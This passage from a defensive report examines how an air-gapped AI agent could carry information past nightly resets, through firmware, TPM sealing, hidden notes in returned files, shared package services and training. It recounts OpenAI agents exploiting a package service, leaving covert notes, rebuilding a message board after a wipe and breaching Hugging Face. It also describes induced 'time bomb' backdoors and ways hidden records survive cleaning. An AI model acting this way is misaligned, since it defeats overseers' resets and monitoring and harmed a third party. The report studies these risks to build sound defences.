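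Sealing can also help information survive a reset. If Monday's run could seal a note with the TPM and the encrypted note survived somewhere, Wednesday's run could open it because it would start with the same PCR values. The note could survive on the chip itself, since TCG's specification includes storage that keeps its contents without power, and objects that persist across "power cycles and TPM resets". The company should therefore deny the agent's account access to the chip. Clearing the chip every night would be more awkward, because that would also destroy the sealed key.

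### Protecting, detecting and recovering firmware

Measured boot records a change to firmware but doesn't prevent or undo it. Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which is NIST's SP 800-193, sets out a broader scheme in three parts:

- *Protect*: block unauthorised changes, for example by accepting only updates with a valid digital signature.
- *Detect*: find unauthorised changes to the firmware and its critical data before the machine uses them.
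- *Recover*: restore a good copy if the check fails.

According to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, the scheme applies to management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and graphics processors as well as the motherboard. The drug company's nightly wipe leaves out nearly the same list of firmware. In AMI's explanation of the three grades, a machine is "protected" if its critical devices guard against unauthorised changes, "recoverable" if they can detect and repair corruption, and "resilient" if they meet all the guidelines.

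A resilient server is worth paying for here because it can repair its own firmware from a copy that the agent can't reach, which is safer than having a technician rewrite every chip. But a server built to the guidelines still needs updates. In 2025, attackers exploited a login flaw in management-controller software made by AMI, a firmware vendor.

The scheme is also aimed at *unauthorised* changes. If the agent is allowed to change a firmware setting, the new value is authorised and can outlast the wipe. Staff should restore the settings from a saved list as well as check the firmware.

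### When state is supposed to survive

Most trusted-computing research on persistence tries to make information survive, whereas a reset is meant to erase it. For example, a thief could copy the memory of a prepaid card with a balance of £100, spend £90, and restore the copy. To prevent this, the card can keep a counter that only goes up and store the current count with each balance. The restored balance then has an old count, and the card rejects it. This works only if the counter survives power cuts and cannot be turned back.

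Firmware needs similar protection, because an attacker might reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD handles this in its EPYC server processors. Each chip contains a secret number, the root seed. Code built into the chip hashes the seed repeatedly and passes the result to the firmware, with fewer rounds of hashing for newer versions. If s_v is the value for version v, then

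s_(v−1) = H(s_v)

Version 5 can therefore calculate version 4's value by hashing its own once more, but version 4 can't reverse the hash to get version 5's. The chip derives the key that signs its attestation reports from these values, so old firmware shouldn't be able to sign a report that presents it as new.

The drug company's nightly wipe is a rollback, since it deliberately restores old data. The company should never let the firmware return to an older version, but it should always return everything the agent writes to its starting state. The agent should also have no access to any counter that can't go backwards. If Monday's run can raise the counter and Wednesday's run can read it, the counter stores information that no wipe will remove.

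### A computer with no storage of its own

In *State considered harmful* (2015), the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska proposed a laptop that would have nowhere to keep information once the power was off. She started from the problem that firmware is hard to check, because a chip's report of its own contents is only as trustworthy as the chip. She wanted to remove the places where a laptop keeps information so that nobody would have to check them.

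She found four places where an ordinary laptop stores state: the flash chip that holds the main firmware, the small controller that runs the keyboard and battery, add-on devices such as Wi-Fi cards, and the disk. The disk stores it in two ways, because its controller also has firmware. Her design moved all of this state onto a "trusted stick" that the owner would carry. The stick would supply the firmware and operating system in read-only form, with a physical switch to allow updates, and would encrypt anything else that the laptop wrote. Malware could still run, but it couldn't remain on the laptop or hide stolen keys there. A manufacturer's backdoor would also be riskier to use. It couldn't depend on anything stored earlier, so someone who caught it once could reproduce its behavior.

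Rutkowska treated the processor as having no storage, though she didn't know whether a processor could set its own fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set only once. Shen and Qin have since shown that, on one generation of AMD server processors, code running on the built-in security processor can set the fuses.

She also considered an air-gapped version, with the wireless and audio hardware physically switched off. She expected that malware couldn't get stolen data out of it, although one reviewer suggested that malware might signal by varying the processor's load. Carrying files out on a USB stick raised the same problem as the drug company's drive. Using only read-only discs would solve that by making the computer what she called a "black hole", which accepts files and never returns any.

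The full design seems never to have reached the market. Rutkowska left several engineering questions open, including whether Intel's built-in management processor would work with read-only firmware storage. In May 2016, Firmware Security still hoped someone would campaign to get the laptop built (*Petition for Intel to build a no-ME system*, 2016). A simpler version existed. In *Understanding state can be important*, Young (2015) passed on a suggestion to remove a laptop's disk and run Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, from a USB stick. The message compares this to the offline viewing station in SecureDrop, a system that news organisations use to receive documents from sources. SecureDrop's instructions recommended physically removing the station's internal storage and network hardware.

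The full design suits an AI server poorly because Rutkowska advised against separate graphics processors, which usually have their own flash memory. But the company could copy the SecureDrop approach by removing the disk, starting the machine from a write-protected drive, and keeping the agent's files in main memory. That would eliminate the disk's unerased space and hidden spare area. The company would still need to check the firmware in the graphics processors and the management controller.

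### What a successful check proves

If Wednesday's check succeeds, the company knows that the machine started with the same measured software as before. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the goal as showing that software was "authentic and unmodified when the device started". They leave out continuous checks of programs in memory, which they consider a much larger problem. If an agent takes control of the operating system at nine o'clock, a report signed at six won't show it.

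Attestation also can't show whether the software it identifies is safe. The company can measure the file that contains the model's weights and confirm that Monday's run didn't alter them. This check is useful because altered weights could carry information into Wednesday's run. But if the original model already tended to leak information, its hash will still match the reference value every night.

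Another gap is that measured boot normally covers only the programs that start the machine, so a note saved in a data folder doesn't change the PCRs. The company can close this gap by using a read-only disk image, measuring a single hash of the whole image, and connecting no other storage.

Even code can go unmeasured. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and others on virtual machines that are meant to be protected from the server hosting them. Attestation left out certain tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, so a malicious host could use them to run its own code inside the virtual machine's kernel without changing the measurements.

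### Graphics processors and management controllers

The most developed form of attestation on AI servers is part of confidential computing, which lets customers run private work on a computer they don't control. The processor encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine so that the host can't read it, and signs a report on the software loaded at launch. Nvidia extended confidential computing to graphics processors with its H100 generation.

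*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the confidential computing mode of Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. The processor signs a report containing 64 measurement records, which cover items such as its firmware and configuration, and a verifier compares them with approved values from Nvidia. In this mode, the processor can also erase its memory and encryption keys during a reset, before anything else can read that memory. This could help remove leftover data that a new container doesn't necessarily clear.

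These checks can now cover several graphics processors working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combined check of the virtual machine and the graphics processors, with encrypted connections between them. The graphics processors release the keys for those connections only after the check succeeds.

The verifier that Gu and colleagues describe contacts Nvidia's online services to get the approved values and check whether Nvidia has revoked any certificates. The air gap blocks that connection, so the drug company would have to bring the information in by hand and would miss any revocation issued since the last delivery.

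Outsiders also can't inspect much of what they are trusting, because most of Nvidia's system is closed. Some servers may also lack the external security chip that helps check the first firmware. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host, protected mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. They asked Nvidia what these fields do.

Neither report covers the management controller. Gu and colleagues list it among the tools an attacker might use against the graphics processor, so the design tries to protect the customer's data even if somebody has taken over the controller. That is sensible for confidentiality, but the check would still pass if the controller had kept information from Monday. The company has to verify the controller separately, ideally with the kind of firmware protection NIST describes.

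Confidential computing also protects a program from the owner of the machine, whereas the company owns the machine and doesn't trust the program. If the agent runs in encrypted memory, a monitor on the host can't inspect it. The company might reasonably use confidential computing's attestation on a rented server, but on its own machine, measured boot without memory encryption would make the agent easier to supervise.

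### Attacks on the hardware that signs the reports

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signed it has stayed secret. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, described an attack that could extract such keys from recent Intel servers. They placed a device between the memory and the motherboard and observed the encrypted data passing through it. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and they recovered the key from the resulting patterns. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000.

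The key stolen in the TEE.fail attack let researchers produce valid attestation reports for a machine that had no protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own while running work on an unprotected graphics processor. They recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had used similar devices on an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

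The manufacturers don't dispute the results, but they say that physical attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its existing position and advised customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic.

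An agent acting alone could not carry out these attacks, because somebody has to open the case and install the device. TEE.fail also needs control of the operating system's kernel. A locked room is a good defence as long as the company controls who enters. If the company rents the server, it also has to trust the provider's staff. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in a secure place. This is easy to do with one machine, and a key stolen from another server would then be useless against the company.

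The attack that Shen and Qin published in 2026 is more relevant because it needs no physical access. They ran their own code on the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with the protection against old firmware, and extracted the root seed. Anyone who has the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, so a machine running old or altered firmware can appear up to date. A firmware update won't restore trust in that chip, because the seed is part of the hardware.

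AMD published a security brief about the first step. When Shen and Qin reported the second, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on the first step, which exploited a flaw disclosed earlier. An attacker could still forge reports from Milan processors. For the first step, AMD advises securing the flash chip that holds the firmware and rewriting it with an official version.

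An agent could gain the access this attack requires if the company were careless. The attacker needs full administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which the management controller can provide. An agent with an ordinary account has neither. If the research requires administrator rights, the company should grant them only inside a virtual machine, block the server's connection to the controller, and avoid Milan processors.

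## Information that returns through files, shared services and training

A wipe can't erase material that is already outside the machine. If that material comes back, the agent has it again, however thorough the wipe was. Re-ingestion is the general term for a model's earlier output coming back to it, or to another model, as input or training data. This can happen by three routes:

- **Returned files.** Staff load an earlier export, such as a program or a report, onto the freshly wiped machine.
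- **Shared services.** One run writes to something the wipe doesn't cover, such as a server that supplies software packages, and a later run reads it.
- **Training.** A developer trains the model on records of past runs, and the next reset loads the changed model.

At the drug company, information can already return through files, because Wednesday's run starts from Monday's analysis code. It could also return through a shared service if the company put another computer in the locked room for several runs to use, or through training if the company installed a new version of the model whose training included earlier runs.

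### Returned files

During Monday's run, the agent might leave a comment in its code saying that the dates from one hospital look wrong. During Wednesday's run, it will read the comment along with the code, and staff would probably welcome this. But the same file could also carry a hidden note that staff would not want passed on.

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, call this hidden version implicit memory. A model with implicit memory hides information in its output and recovers it when that output comes back in a separate session. The only requirement is that the model eventually receives its own output as input. It needs no database and no change to its weights, because the file stores the information. A different person can bring the file back, and a different model can read it.

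Salem and colleagues argue that this condition is now common. They cite an audit that found AI-generated material in 74% of 900,000 new web pages from April 2025, and statements by Microsoft and Google executives that AI writes or helps to write 20% to 30% of new code. Those figures measure how much AI output is in circulation, but not how often a model reads its own output.

### Why the memory can only grow

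A model can add to implicit memory but can't reliably delete from it. Suppose Monday's run hides note A in the code, and Wednesday's run adds note B. If the code contains only A on Friday, Friday's run can't tell whether B was deleted or staff loaded Monday's copy by mistake. Any scheme that has to work with old copies must therefore treat a missing note as one that hasn't been added yet.

A memory made of n yes-or-no marks that a model can set but never clear can change at most n times, while an ordinary n-bit counter can take 2ⁿ different values. For eight marks, that is eight changes compared with 256 values. Any count is only a minimum, because sessions that started from an old copy leave their marks on a version that may never come back.

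The limitation also helps the company. If staff revert the code to a copy from before the agent first changed it, they erase everything its later runs added, and the agent has no other copy to restore it from.

### What the researchers induced

Salem and colleagues deliberately gave models implicit memory, either by describing the scheme in the models' instructions or by training the models on examples of it. The simplest version counted how many times a piece of text had passed through the model. Another counted only the sessions that mentioned profit.

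Their main demonstration was a backdoor they call a time bomb. The model checked for eight signs that a user's business was in trouble, such as unpaid wages or a tax claim, and kept a hidden record of those it had found. Once it had found all eight, it recommended a made-up cryptocurrency. A tester who tried one question at a time would be unlikely to trigger the backdoor.

| How they induced the memory | Models | Record updated exactly right | Backdoor went off too early |
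|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-5.2 with reasoning off | 31% | 13% |
| Instructions | GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 81% | 0.2% |
| Training | Six small open models | 89–91% | 1.3–1.9% |

For the middle column, a model had to preserve every sign in the record it received and add any new ones. Even the smallest trained model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did this better than GPT-5.2. The training changed performance on ordinary requests by less than 1%, so a routine quality check would not reveal the backdoor.

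At a 90% success rate, eight updates in a row would all be correct only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), assuming errors are independent. At the drug company's pace of one run every two days, eight updates would take about two weeks. A sender could compensate for errors by repeating important information.

All of this was induced, and Salem and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they did not claim implicit memory arose unprompted in the models of the time. They think future models might develop it if carrying information forward helped with long tasks. They didn't test for unprompted memory, so their statement about the models of the time is a judgement.

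### How well cleaning works

The form of the hidden record determines how well cleaning removes it. In the time-bomb tests, software that stripped out unusual characters removed the record completely, and so did having another model paraphrase the text.

Salem and colleagues then tried a scheme that put the information in the content of the answer. Stripping characters had no effect on it, and after paraphrasing a reader could still recover the full record from 95% of the texts, compared with 98% before. But this scheme was much harder for a model to carry out. In a test like the earlier ones, GPT-5.2 got it completely right only 18% of the time.

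Paraphrasing every returned file would therefore stop only the easy methods. That is worthwhile protection against an agent from early 2026, but newer models may be better at the hard ones. Salem and colleagues also suspect that training could teach a model the hard methods more reliably than instructions did.

### Notes in OpenAI's package service

In 2026, agents at OpenAI left notes for other agents, although nobody had planned this. They wrote mostly in abbreviated English and didn't need a hidden code.

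OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and meant most of the agents to work separately. Many containers had no internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service that it hosted on its research network. Many runs shared one login, and anything they wrote to the service stayed there when their containers closed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

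| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries an exploit on the package service. It fails but leaves a file behind. |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note asking whether anyone has a file that its task needs. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through an exploit, partly with the help of shared notes. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service through another exploit. |
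| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the notes. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the service, and it fails. |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. |

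The agent that wrote the note of 12 May had reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the missing file. The next day, other agents found such notes while exploring the service and began to write their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a common pattern in which one agent leaves a note, usually as external memory, and others find it and realise they can use the same place to collaborate.

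### The board came back after the rebuild

OpenAI rebuilt the service to repair a security breach, which cleared the notes as a side effect. The leaders handling the breach did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Another internal team, however, had seen the notes and the unauthorised internet access in late May. The rebuild removed the shared login and blocked the known exploit. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

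The agents found a different way to leave notes. In OpenAI's log, the first of these notes appears at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about 63 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Most of that time passed before the tests had properly restarted. The earliest runs that outside investigators examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the agents took roughly 19 hours to find the new method.

Those investigators were two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

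At about 23:00 on 8 July, an agent looking for a way around an impossible task started the main board, unaware that there had already been another since the rebuild. Three hours after the board's first real message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

This incident bears on Schroeder de Witt's argument that copies of one model might settle on the same hiding place without communicating. METR saw agents immediately understand notes that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model with similar tasks. Two agents also separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours. But the package service was one of the few places outside their containers that the agents could reach, so they had little choice about where to look. The incident shows that copies can find each other in an obvious place, but not how often they would do so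 in less obvious ones.

### What outlasted a run

Most of the messages were between agents running at the same time. The important cases for persistence are those where information reached an agent after a reset or after the agent that wrote it had stopped.

The containers sometimes crashed and reverted to an earlier state during a run, which also erased the agent's memory of recent work but not its messages on the board. METR found that agents seemingly began to back up their notes on the board for this reason. They also built an automatic log of when resets happened.

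Agents also passed work on to successors. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then assigned work to hundreds of agents, many of which had no connection to the original task.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. The board remained, and a later group of agents found it and adopted the first group's method for proving who had written a message.

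In the clearest example, on 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier runs had left in a readable part of the service and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not need to keep anything running. Eric Wallace, the technical lead of an OpenAI alignment team (SC Media, *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’*, 2026), described the general problem at the Black Hat security conference. He said that once one model finds a way in, it can "leave the door open for other agents" (IANS Research, *Black Hat*, 2026).

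### Impossible tasks

The July agents were taking a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, and some were probably impossible. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

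Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Both findings make sense if agents look for outside help after their own attempts fail. The drug company could make its agent less likely to do this by telling it that "the records can't answer this question" is an acceptable result.

### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI investigated its own systems, and METR did not try to confirm the company's account. METR's team spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI set the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the team's report. METR states that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of the short visits and the limited scope.

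METR also had too much material to read. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled the team. The basic facts about the board are more certain than the details of any one agent's motives, because the messages survive and the team traced a random sample of them back to the agents that wrote them.

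### What applies to an air-gapped machine

OpenAI's sandboxes were not air-gapped, because they had a live network connection to the package service, which could reach the internet. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in that service. The drug company's machine has no such connection, so the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence of what the company's agent could reach.

The scale also differs, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and the drug company runs one at a time. The July agents were also taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI's standard instructions and software for public products reduced the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure more than 100-fold. But OpenAI measured attacks, and an agent can leave a note without attacking anything.

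Notes can survive the same way behind an air gap, because the method didn't depend on the internet. Suppose the company puts a second computer in the locked room to supply software packages, and wipes only the agent's machine. Neither computer has an outside connection, so the air gap is intact. But if Monday's run can write to the second computer and Wednesday's run can read it, that computer serves as the same kind of board. A shared disk, a code repository or a queue of pending jobs could serve the same purpose.

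OpenAI's rebuild also shows that wiping that second computer once after an incident removes the existing notes but doesn't stop later runs from leaving new ones if they can still write there. Wiping it before every run would prevent notes from passing from one run to the next.

### Training on past runs

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent solves a task with help from an unauthorised note and the scoring doesn't penalise this, training can strengthen the habit of looking for notes. Every fresh copy of the updated model then starts with that habit, even if the notes have been deleted.

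OpenAI's main July model went through this kind of training while the first board existed. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses OpenAI's conference talk to date the start of its training to 11 June, 25 days before the rebuild, and notes that the model could benefit from messages left by earlier models.

OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning of agents from one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI also found cases in which training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings or using improvised channels.

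The behaviour was observed, but its explanation is inferred. OpenAI believes the habit began when models applied what they had learned in authorised teamwork to situations where they were supposed to work alone. It thinks reinforcement then made them more likely to use the package service as a message board. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside its agreed scope.

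The timing alone can't show that exposure to the first board caused the second. The agents that started the first board in May had no earlier board on that service to learn from, so a model can evidently think of creating one without seeing an example. Both models might have thought of it because they had similar training and similarly impossible tasks. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could train two copies of a model identically, give only one access to a board, and compare how often each creates a new one. It has not reported such an experiment.

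The reports do not show that the model memorised particular messages from the first board. The agents used a new method in July, which suggests that training, if it had any effect, changed their general behaviour. A habit of leaving notes is less specific information than the result of a drug trial, but it makes files and shared services more dangerous as routes, because an agent is more likely to look for notes from the previous run.

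### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design:

1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher produces unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences.
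3. They train a second model, the student, on that data.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes takes on the teacher's trait. For example, it may name the cat as its favourite animal or answer with cat puns. In one test by Cloud and colleagues, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls raised the share of students' answers naming the owl from 12% to more than 60%.

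Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student started from different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message that any reader could decode. A likelier explanation is that two models with the same starting weights are so similar that learning to imitate one kind of output also shifts the student's other outputs.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in Gemma-3-4B, another small open model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that uses less computing power, leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small number of added ones. If that is right, training that changes all the weights may not pass on traits in this way. Outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models,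 because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

A company could easily meet this condition by accident. If it trains the next version of its agent on datasets the current version produced, teacher and student share a base model. The published results concern traits such as a favourite animal, so they don't show whether a fact such as "the drug failed" would pass in the same way.

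### Clean inputs

Returned files cannot carry information into a new run if the company starts every run with only the original records, instructions written by staff, and software from a trusted supplier, and loads nothing that an earlier run produced. Staff should list the files they load, with each file's origin and hash, so that a colleague can check the list before the run begins.

This makes long projects harder, because if Wednesday's run can't use Monday's code, it has to spend part of its 24 hours rewriting that code. The company could allow longer runs between wipes, which would reduce the number of handovers but give each run more time to accumulate information. It could also restrict which files it returns, since the log₂ N limit on exports also applies to returned files. Returning a short form of numbers instead of a program would lower that limit by a factor of about 2,000.

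When staff need to return a program to the agent, someone can write a new version from a description of what the program should do. Staff also need to be careful with their instructions, because copying a paragraph from Monday's report into Wednesday's task returns part of a file to the agent.

Salem and colleagues suggest testing for hidden influence by replacing a model's earlier output with another model's and checking whether the first model's behaviour changes. The company could run the agent once with Monday's code and once with an independent program that does the same job. A difference in the results would need an explanation, though the cause might be innocent, and matching results from a single pair of runs would prove little.

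### No writable shared service

The safest option is to run no package service. Staff can install the agent's packages on the disk image before the first run, and the nightly wipe will then restore them. The agent will sometimes lack a package and have to wait until the next cycle. OpenAI did something similar after the incident, removing Artifactory from its research sandboxes.

If several runs must share a service, it should be read-only in practice as well as in name. METR reports that the July agents could post messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. A service that stores new material in response to requests can change even when its users don't have permission to edit it. The company should therefore supply packages from fixed storage that no request can alter, and keep any usage logs where the agent can't read them.

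Staff can test whether information survives a reset in much the same way that Eclypsium tested rented servers. They ask the agent to leave a harmless marker anywhere it can, carry out the normal reset, and then ask the agent to look for the marker in the next run. Finding it proves that a route exists, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that none does, because an agent may miss a place that a later one would find.

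The drug company also needs a rule for what to do when someone finds a note. In June, OpenAI's staff found the message board seven days before the outage and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run after one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Any unexplained message from an earlier run should be enough reason for the drug company to stop the current run and save a copy of the machine before wiping it.

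### Reviewing outputs before training

Loading the same unchanged weights every night keeps past runs from influencing the model through training. Before switching to a newer version, the company should find out whether the developer trained it on transcripts or exports from the company's earlier runs. The air gap reduces this risk because the developer can't collect transcripts that never leave the room. Attestation can't be used to check for such training, because it doesn't show what a model has learned.

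A developer that trains on past runs should keep the records separate until someone has reviewed them, and exclude any run that succeeded through an unauthorised channel. It should also keep a copy of the weights from before the training. If a problem appears later, it can restore that copy, just as a nightly wipe restores a stored disk image. In late July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and the models derived from it, and locked away the weights.

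OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI improved those monitors with the incident in mind, so they may be worse at detecting a new kind of behaviour.

A review can catch a note that asks other agents for help, but it can't be expected to catch subliminal learning, because the number sequences don't mention the trait. A developer that distrusts the model that produced the data should leave the data out of training, or at least use it only to train a model with a different base.
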